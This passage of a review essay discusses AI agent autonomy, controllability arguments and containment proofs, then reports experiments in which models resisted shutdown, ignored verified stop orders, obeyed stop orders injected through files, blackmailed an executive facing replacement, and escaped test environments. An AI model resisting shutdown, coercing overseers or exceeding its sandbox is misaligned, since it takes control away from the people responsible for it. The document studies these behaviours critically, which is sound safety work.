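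Trumpler and colleagues avoid this by measuring autonomy from records of actual use. For each task, they identify whether a person delegates it to the agent outright, the agent consults a person along the way, or the two work on it together. They also separate authority (which decisions an agent is permitted to make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). Continuous records can show that an agent has begun to consult people less often, but not whether an engineer who clicked "approve" read the request.

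### Reach, long runs and goals of one's own

Feng and colleagues define agency as an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools it has. A program that can only call a calculator but processes thousands of sums unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can access a company's entire network but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A company can therefore remove tools to reduce the damage an agent might do, without adding approval steps. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the distinction but finds no systematic account of how engineers should adjust either one in a working system.

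How long a system works unattended is a poor measure of its autonomy, although roboticists often define autonomy as operating without a human for a protracted period. A thermostat works alone for years without being highly autonomous. The software agent could make its two hundred edits in ten minutes or six hours, depending on its computer's speed, and the engineer would be no more involved in either case. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, distinguishes autonomy from temporal coherence, the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent. An agent that forgets its instructions after an hour has lost coherence, but it is still just as autonomous if nobody is watching it.

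In philosophy, autonomy means deciding one's own goals, but an agent need not do that to rank at the top of the usual autonomy scales. In the levels that Trumpler and colleagues draw from earlier work, the human owns the goal throughout, while the agent takes over interpreting it, breaking it into parts and forming tasks. The distinction between given and self-chosen goals is less sharp in practice, because pursuing an intermediate goal, such as switching off a security check, can do as much harm as pursuing a goal the system invents for itself.

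### Autonomy in the EU AI Act and in the compendium

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to the Act's preamble, this means some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention, so even a little autonomy satisfies this part of the definition. The Act also requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with, among other things, the system's level of autonomy. It has no scale for measuring autonomy, so providers have to judge that level themselves.

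Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and treat it as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent. A system may be able to do more without guidance than its design permits. If the software agent can finish the payment job alone but its program halts it before every edit, it has high autonomy by the compendium's definition and low autonomy by that of Feng and colleagues. The Act's wording covers both what a system is designed to do and its ability to operate without people. The design matters more for day-to-day oversight, while the capacity indicates what would happen if someone removed the halts.

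The compendium also compares several scales of autonomy. One ranks agents by how many tasks they perform without oversight, another by the AI's role, and the OECD's by whether a person has to approve an action, can stop it or has no part in it. The labels can be confusing, because the "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of the scale by Morris and colleagues but the person at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues. Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

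### Proposals to bar full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limit on autonomy and ranks agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, selects which function to run, and decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

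Mitchell and colleagues reason that people cede some control at each level of autonomy, and that risk grows with the control ceded because errors cascade from step to step and harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Up to the fourth level, developers still determine which functions exist, so they can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may build a way around the block. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would offset this risk, and conclude that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

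The point about code is the strongest part because it identifies a specific safeguard that stops working. The general claim that risk rises with autonomy has less support. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys and news articles, and reasoned about how each level of autonomy affects fourteen values such as privacy and safety. They did not measure rates of harm, and they found that autonomy brings benefits as well as risks for several values, including efficiency. The first premise also puts autonomy and control back on a single scale, which Shneiderman rejects. On the missing benefit, Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may be justified in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that people would only introduce errors.

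Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case supports having a human check before an irreversible act, provided the people checking have a second source of information. It has little bearing on whether an agent should be allowed to write and run its own code.

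*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently. It uses a three-level scale from 1990, on which a system first achieves set objectives, then adapts to changes in its environment, and finally develops its own objectives. A system at the last level is fully autonomous if it also lacks responsible human oversight. The paper makes twelve arguments against full autonomy, citing tests in which advanced models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable oversight controls. It also cites the OECD's count of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose to over 600 after February 2023. But far more people were using AI by then, and the count doesn't separate autonomous systems from chatbots.

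The two limits would bar different systems. The software agent writes and runs code, so Mitchell and colleagues would bar it unless the company confined what that code could do. Adewumi and colleagues would not count it as fully autonomous, because its objective came from the engineer. If a system chose its own objectives but had only a fixed set of functions, Adewumi and colleagues would count it as fully autonomous if nobody oversaw it, while Mitchell and colleagues would place it only at their fourth level. Whether Lassiter and Bent are right that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation therefore also depends on the scale used.

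Adewumi and colleagues consider the objection that people are a bottleneck and that progress would be faster without them. They reply that people lose their sense of worth when they can't contribute meaningfully, which may be true but doesn't dispute the gain in speed. They also let developers and others involved decide what counts as responsible oversight in each use. Unless someone sets a minimum, a company could stay under the ceiling by having an employee briefly check a log once a week.

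## The argument that control falls as autonomy rises, and the objections to it

Proposals to bar full autonomy assume that people can stay in control of systems below the limit. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that they can't once AI becomes much more capable than its makers. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person) that keeps improving itself, and reasons that people who could control it could also control anything simpler. He grants that simple programs can be controlled, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, because programmers can verify every line.

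The paper collects impossibility results from thirteen fields, including voting theory and physics. Yampolskiy doesn't number his premises, but the core of the argument is roughly this:

1. As AI systems become more capable, people give them more autonomy.
2. Whatever autonomy a system gains, people lose in control.
3. To control a system, people must understand it and predict what it will do.
4. People can't fully understand or reliably predict a system more capable than themselves.
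5. No general procedure can certify that a system is safe.
6. When the survival of humanity is at stake, partial control is not enough.

He concludes that people cannot remain safely in control of a superintelligence. His standard is very high because he asks for both safety and control "with 100% certainty". He accepts that people may control some systems in some situations.

### Two curves and an impossible order

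A figure in the paper shows autonomy rising and control falling as a system becomes more capable, with the two curves crossing. Yampolskiy says people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that a system at this equilibrium could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

The curves are a sketch, because the paper defines no unit for autonomy or control and measures neither. Without a common scale, the point where the curves cross has no particular meaning. The figure also shows only one level of control for each level of capability, so a company that reviews its software agent's changes would appear at the same point as one that runs the same model without review.

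Yampolskiy supports the figure by arguing that none of his four kinds of control, from literal obedience to full delegation, combines control with safety. His argument against literal obedience is a paradox in which someone orders the system to disobey. If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and distinguishes it from an order nobody can carry out, such as drawing a four-sided triangle.

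The paradox shows that no system can obey every order that can be put into words. But that is as true of a soldier or a primitive chatbot as of a superintelligence, so it can't explain why control would fall as capability rises. It also doesn't affect control in the sense of causing or preventing behaviour as intended, because a person who shouts "Disobey!" has no particular behaviour in mind. A switch that cuts the power, for example, works regardless of the machine's orders.

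A more serious problem is that people who control an AI system may give it malicious orders. If the system refuses, it has overruled a human. Yampolskiy concludes that people can put an AI in control or keep control themselves, but that neither option gives them both control and safety. He treats humanity as a single controller. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large payment and its software refuses an order from only one of them, the bank still controls the software. It is harder to say who would restrain the owner of a very powerful system, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

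### From the halting problem to the harming problem

A mathematical proof supports the premise that no general procedure can certify safety. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether a program could check any other program for harm before it runs.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Then another program, Q, could read the text of any program P and use Halt to check whether P finishes when given its own text as input. Q is written to run for ever if Halt predicts that P finishes, and to finish if Halt predicts that P runs for ever. When Q is given its own text, it does the opposite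 of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about Q and cannot exist as supposed.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly determines whether program R, given data D, would harm people. A containment system could use it to block R if it is harmful and let it run otherwise.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, in isolation, so this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a routine called HarmHumans, which does hurt people.
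3. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T finishes:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

4. Anyone with the program Harm could thus find out whether any T finishes on any I. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate every other program, that its data may include any input, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that strict containment is impossible.

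They add Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular command, which a word search can check.

### Particular programs and cautious checkers

A problem is undecidable when no single method gives the right answer for every case in an infinite collection. People may still be able to settle any particular case. Yampolskiy himself notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

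Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, to show how hard particular cases can be. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. Volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge have since settled them all, and in 2024 they completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state program beats the known record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable. For six-state programs, the record number of symbols in 2016 already had more than 18,000 digits.

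The containment proof also requires a checker that never raises a false alarm and never misses a harmful program. A simpler checker could block every program that contains a call to HarmHumans. It would block HaltHarm for every T and I, even when T never finishes and nobody would be harmed. Those cases are false alarms, but the checker would stop every program that needs this call to hurt people. In practice, harmful actions aren't labeled, and a checker may be unable to distinguish switching off a security check from ordinary work. A cautious checker would therefore have to permit only actions from an approved list, which makes the system less useful.

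Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If a program without outside input is still running after $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will run forever, so the halting problem is decidable for such a machine. But for one kilobyte of memory, $2^n$ is about $10^{2466}$. Real systems are hard to check because checking takes too long and people struggle to state what they want to check.

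Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate an appeal to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has specified properties. They reply that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, take the state of the world as its input, and be wanted for problems like epidemics and poverty, which don't allow such restrictions. The breadth of the input is a real difficulty, but using a general-purpose language doesn't rule out verification. Programmers can write noughts and crosses in such a language and still prove that the program never makes an illegal move.

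The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes a broader objection. The task is not to control a machine that might as well have arrived from outer space, because developers can design a system to be safe from the start. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that it will happen. A leading machine learning conference draws about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, their share of the work is

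$$\frac{100\times 10}{100\times 10+9{,}900}\approx 9\%,$$

which leaves a 91 per cent chance that the first general AI will be what he calls an arbitrary one.

Workshop attendance is a poor guide to how laboratories build their systems. More importantly, "arbitrary" in the theorem means that the checker must be right about every possible program, while in the estimate it means that the developers didn't think about safety. Carelessness can make a program dangerous and very hard to analyse, but it doesn't make questions about that one program undecidable.

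### What proof can cover

A stronger reply to Russell is that nobody builds neural networks in a way that makes proof easy, because training does not tie any part of the network to a stated requirement. Proofs are still possible for a small network, such as the scoring network with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, each of which turns negative numbers into zero. A supervisor might require that another missed payment never lowers anyone's estimated risk. For any applicant, each neuron is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it produces zero). Among applicants who share an on-off pattern, the log-odds of default are a linear function of the inputs, as in logistic regression, so missed payments have a fixed weight. The network meets the requirement if this weight is not negative in any pattern that an applicant can produce. There are at most $2^{200}$ patterns, or about $10^{60}$.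 Software can't check them one at a time, but it can rule out large groups together, which is often enough for networks of this size.

A language model has far more patterns. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to translate "never harms people" into a condition on the model's outputs, which nobody knows how to do.

Proving properties of ordinary software now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, in work with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to patch the code before it could prove anything. For comparison,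 Anthropic notes that experts once spent 20 person-years verifying the core of a single operating system.

The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of the project's test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

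The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one kind of chip, RISC-V, running Linux. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, and it doesn't mean the results are right, so an image library could pass and still turn every picture upside down. Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux.

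Proofs are becoming easier to produce, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so choosing those is now the hardest work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

None of these proofs is about Claude, whose parameters are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. But checking the proofs doesn't require understanding Claude, because a separate program checks every step. A false step fails the check whether it comes from a person, a careless model or a deceitful one. People can therefore rely on some work by a system they don't understand, even work they could never have done themselves.

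The company with the payment software could use the same method by accepting the agent's changes only with a proof that every payment passes the security check before it leaves. An agent that had switched off the check could not have supplied that proof. But the company would have had to think of this requirement beforehand. It would also need other safeguards for everything it can't specify, such as whether a new refund rule is fair to customers.

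### Whether control requires understanding

The premise that control requires understanding comes partly from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Yampolskiy cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence, so they can't control it.

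To have a "model" in this sense, the regulator only has to match its responses to the differences in the system that matter for its target. A thermostat contains no model of the boiler and distinguishes only between a room that is too cold and one that is warm enough.

People also control processes whose workings they can't explain. Anaesthetists put patients to sleep and woke them for more than a century before researchers had a detailed account of how the drugs act on the brain. They watched breathing and pulse and adjusted the dose. That worked because they could measure and change what mattered, and had seen many similar patients.

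Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. Someone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, but can predict that the program will win and won't move a rook diagonally. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still be better than guessing. For control, the most useful predictions are often about what can't happen. If the software agent has no key to the live payment system, the engineer doesn't need to predict how it would use one.

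He similarly argues that people can never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of states and those minds have far more. But engineers understand modern processors even though nobody can keep track of all their billions of transistors. They work at several levels of abstraction and ignore most of the detail at each one. Counting states doesn't settle whether people can understand a trained network in the same way, which is a question for research.

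The anaesthesia example has a weakness, however, because a drug doesn't behave differently when someone is measuring it, whereas an AI system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. Its past behaviour is then a poor guide to what it will do in new situations. Understanding how the system works would provide evidence that its behaviour alone can't, which is also Amodei's reason for wanting to look inside models. Without that understanding, people have to rely more on barriers that hold however the system behaves.

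Yampolskiy also warns against mistaking a good outcome for control. Babies get far more capable adults to look after them without understanding those adults, and are much better off for it, but the parents are in control.

### Permissions and partial control

Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with everything that may disturb the system. Yampolskiy infers from this that a superintelligence able to cope safely with the real world would have to be so inventive that nobody could limit its outputs. But a barrier can limit the effects of those outputs. One such barrier is a limit on permissions, meaning the files, accounts and networks that a system can reach. Similarly, a payment system that rejects every unsigned change needs only that one response to deal with many different attempts.

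Yampolskiy also quotes an assessment that using a separate module to restrict an AI's actions to a valid set is "marginally more feasible" than proving things about the AI. Such a module could be used with neural networks as well as other designs.

He replies that barriers leak. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a perfectly leakproof system impossible or at least pointless, since people learn nothing from a machine that no information can leave. Any useful system has a channel to the outside, and a sufficiently capable system might exploit the people at the other end. That limits how much anyone should trust a barrier against a superintelligence, but it's a much weaker reason to give today's software agents access to accounts that their tasks don't require.

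Companies may also remove the barriers themselves. Yampolskiy expects that in any joint system of human and machine, the human will become a bottleneck and eventually drop out. He also quotes Theodore Kaczynski's warning, in his anti-technology manifesto, that people may come to depend on machines too heavily to switch them off. These are predictions about what people will choose to do, and competition makes them plausible. But if companies give up control because it costs money, a law, a contract or an insurer can change that choice, which would be impossible if the loss of control followed from a mathematical limit.

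Imperfect control is also normal in engineering. Yampolskiy's impossibility results include Ashby's observation that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it needs an error to respond to. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm by correcting the temperature after it drifts slightly.

Yampolskiy replies that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The stakes justify a stricter standard, but safety is still a matter of degree. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is $p$ each year, independently of earlier years, the chance of at least one in fifty years is $1-(1-p)^{50}$. That is about 39 per cent if $p$ is 1 per cent, and about half a per cent if $p$ is 0.01 per cent. Neither case is perfectly safe, but the second is much safer. The first figure also supports Yampolskiy's concern, because a risk that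 looks small in any one year becomes very large over many years. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate $p$ for a superintelligence.

### Control as a range of measures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They also reject the picture of a single contest between people and a superior mind. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they don't use the word to play down AI's effects.

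In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe control as a combination of technical, organisational and policy measures. They want research on better ways to control capable agents, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They favour defending against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of treating every agent that escapes its limits as the start of a catastrophe.

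On this view, people don't lose control all at once when a system passes some level of capability. They can lose one safeguard and still have others, and they can add safeguards as capability grows. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, provided companies and governments invest enough. They think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment.

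The essay followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. In its authors' judgement, known methods would have prevented the most prominent one, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. They also concede that their earlier essay was too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This concession matters because an available safeguard gives nobody any control if the company doesn't use it. It makes Yampolskiy's forecast that people will hand over control more plausible, but it doesn't strengthen his claim that they must.

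In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position and put more weight on what happens when safeguards fail. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", with alignment as only one part, and call resilience the most neglected component. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society needs protection even against systems whose owners take no precautions, and controlling one laboratory's model cannot provide it.

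This reply depends on failures being survivable and coming early enough for people to learn from them. Kapoor and Narayanan see support for this in the recent incidents, because the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues instead that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. Yampolskiy likewise thinks people will get only one chance at the hardest case. The incidents are good evidence about current agents, but they can't show that a far more capable one would also be caught early, because it might be better at hiding.

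The two sides still agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written with people who expect superintelligence soon, recommends keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. People can accept that limit now without settling whether a superintelligence is controllable.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who think people can control a superintelligence. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and he found no proof or rigorous argument that this one can be. He also found no rigorous earlier work supporting the pessimistic view.

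He also quotes people who disagree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, holds that failure to solve a problem so far is weak evidence that it is impossible.

The claim that control is impossible needs proof just as much as the claim that people will be able to control every future AI. Yampolskiy's paper doesn't prove impossibility, because its theorems concern arbitrary programs, contradictory orders and perfect prediction. A company that wants to release a system only has to make the case that this system, with these permissions, is safe enough for this use. It is reasonable to demand that evidence from the company, because it has the test data and expects the profit, while other people bear much of the risk.

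Aircraft makers already work under such a rule. They show that dangerous failures are sufficiently rare, not that a crash is impossible, and the limit is stricter the worse the consequences would be. For a failure that would destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion per flight hour. Under a similar rule, a noughts-and-crosses program would need almost no evidence, and an agent with access to payments would need a good deal. A system that might prevent all later correction would need more evidence than anyone can currently supply, which would be a reason not to build it even if every theorem in Yampolskiy's paper turned out to be irrelevant.

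The liability that Kapoor and Narayanan favour also puts the burden on the company, but only after something has gone wrong. That can work for a lost payment, but not for losses too large for any company to repay, where the evidence has to come before release.

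## What use, tests and incidents show about stopping and correcting AI agents

A company that has to show it can control an agent can draw on usage records, shutdown tests and reports of past incidents. Usage records show how often people exercise oversight by approving, interrupting or correcting an agent. Shutdown tests show whether an agent obeys an order to stop, which Yampolskiy calls explicit control. Incident reports show whether people noticed harmful behaviour and ended it in time with the barriers and monitoring they had.

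### Approvals and interruptions in daily use

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its agents, based on millions of interactions. Much of it concerns Claude Code, an agent for programmers. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, notes that Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action. Users can choose to let the agent run without approvals.

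Users let AI agents act without approving each step more often as they gain experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work an agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Part of that increase is expected, because users who have switched off approvals can no longer stop the agent by rejecting an action and have to interrupt it instead.

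Experienced users seem to move from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. They keep control only if they step in before any damage is done, and the figures don't show whether they do. According to Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, users in the study interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was stuck or slow in 17 per cent. Most of this sounds like ordinary guidance.

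On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. These pauses help only when the agent detects that something is unclear.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of an agent's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or users may have approved them without reading them.

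The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain the change. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy users give them a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. But an agent that fails at half of such tasks needs supervision, so part of the overhang may be good judgement by users. The data predate several generations of more capable models.

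### Telling a model to shut down before it has finished

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shuts it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total and a rate of 97 per cent for the model that resisted most often.

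The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt made clear that they should comply even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

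Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that models resist shutdown in this test because their instructions are ambiguous, not because they are trying to survive. The models are told to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which comes first. The team rebuilt the test for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each version 1,000 times. It counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately run the command, even if it only took a quick look at the files.

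| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. In a third of its failures in the original version, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concludes that the test is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

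The replacement version is the strongest evidence for this view, because a drive to survive should have appeared there. But 1,000 successes in a row don't rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5 per cent until $p$ reaches about 0.3 per cent. A company running 10,000 agents under the same conditions could still expect up to about 30 of them to resist. The team says its wording may not work in other settings, and it found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own.

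A commenter on the post objects that accepting the explanation means conceding the main point: the models worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. The same reasoning applies to almost any task. Instructions outweighed it in this test, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter replies that following the instructions for one task is enough to explain the results. The test can't show who is right, and the answer matters a lot for more capable agents. When an engineer needs to stop an agent now, an ambiguous order that fails is dangerous whatever the reason.

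Thorstad urges caution about drawing conclusions for catastrophic risk, because the test used a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only for prompts that tell the model to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs.

Tests also differ in what they count as resistance. Under the scoring rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model may offer to export data or write handover notes, provided it doesn't ask for a delay. Google DeepMind would count such an offer as a failure. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings),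 so a good result on one safety test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

### Genuine and forged stop orders

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. It inserted a stop order into recorded software jobs and logged the agent's reply. It covered seven models, 150 jobs, six kinds of order and ten positions in each job, for a total of 63,000 tests. An agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator.

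Across the three sets of jobs, agents failed to stop in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of tests. These rates are far lower than Palisade's, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. The results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, show why the signature matters. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop order in a file or query result that the agent read.

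| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped on a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

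An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. If the company's payment agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outsider who got one line of text into a file could probably stop the work. With Fable 5, the outsider would probably fail, but the engineer would also fail in nearly a quarter of cases without a signature. The signature lets an agent obey the right person, which gives the operator more control without giving more to everyone else.

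Agents can fail to follow an order even after confirming that it is genuine. In the jobs taken from real developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after this confirmation. Kimi K3, for example, checked one order and then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Some agents treated a warning about their budget as a reason to hurry. In the runs without a signature, 77 per cent of the failures were silent. The agent just carried on working, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss these failures.

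Biyani and colleagues tested how agents reply to a stop order, so an agent that manipulated people into never giving one would still score perfectly. *The Law of Stop* cites an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, facing replacement in a simulated company, blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. The scenario was artificial, but it shows that obeying a stop order and leaving people free to give one are separate properties.

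The tests also measured only whether the agent agreed to stop. An operator who can end the process from outside doesn't need the agent's agreement. Cooperation matters most when stopping the agent abruptly would do damage, for instance halfway through a transfer of customer records, or when the agent has already started processes elsewhere.

### How far training carries over

Developers want agents to stop under any reasonable wording of the instruction, and they try to train them to do so. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that some training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve results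 in separate audits. A developer who trains an agent on shutdown tests could therefore end up with one that passes those tests but does not stop reliably in other situations.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the first describes methods that worked in particular experiments and the second describes the usual result. A company can count training as one safeguard, but it can't assume that good behaviour in familiar tasks will continue in new ones.

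Training an agent to be more useful can also make it harder to control. Customers want an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle, but not when the obstacle is a safeguard. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

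### The break-in at Hugging Face

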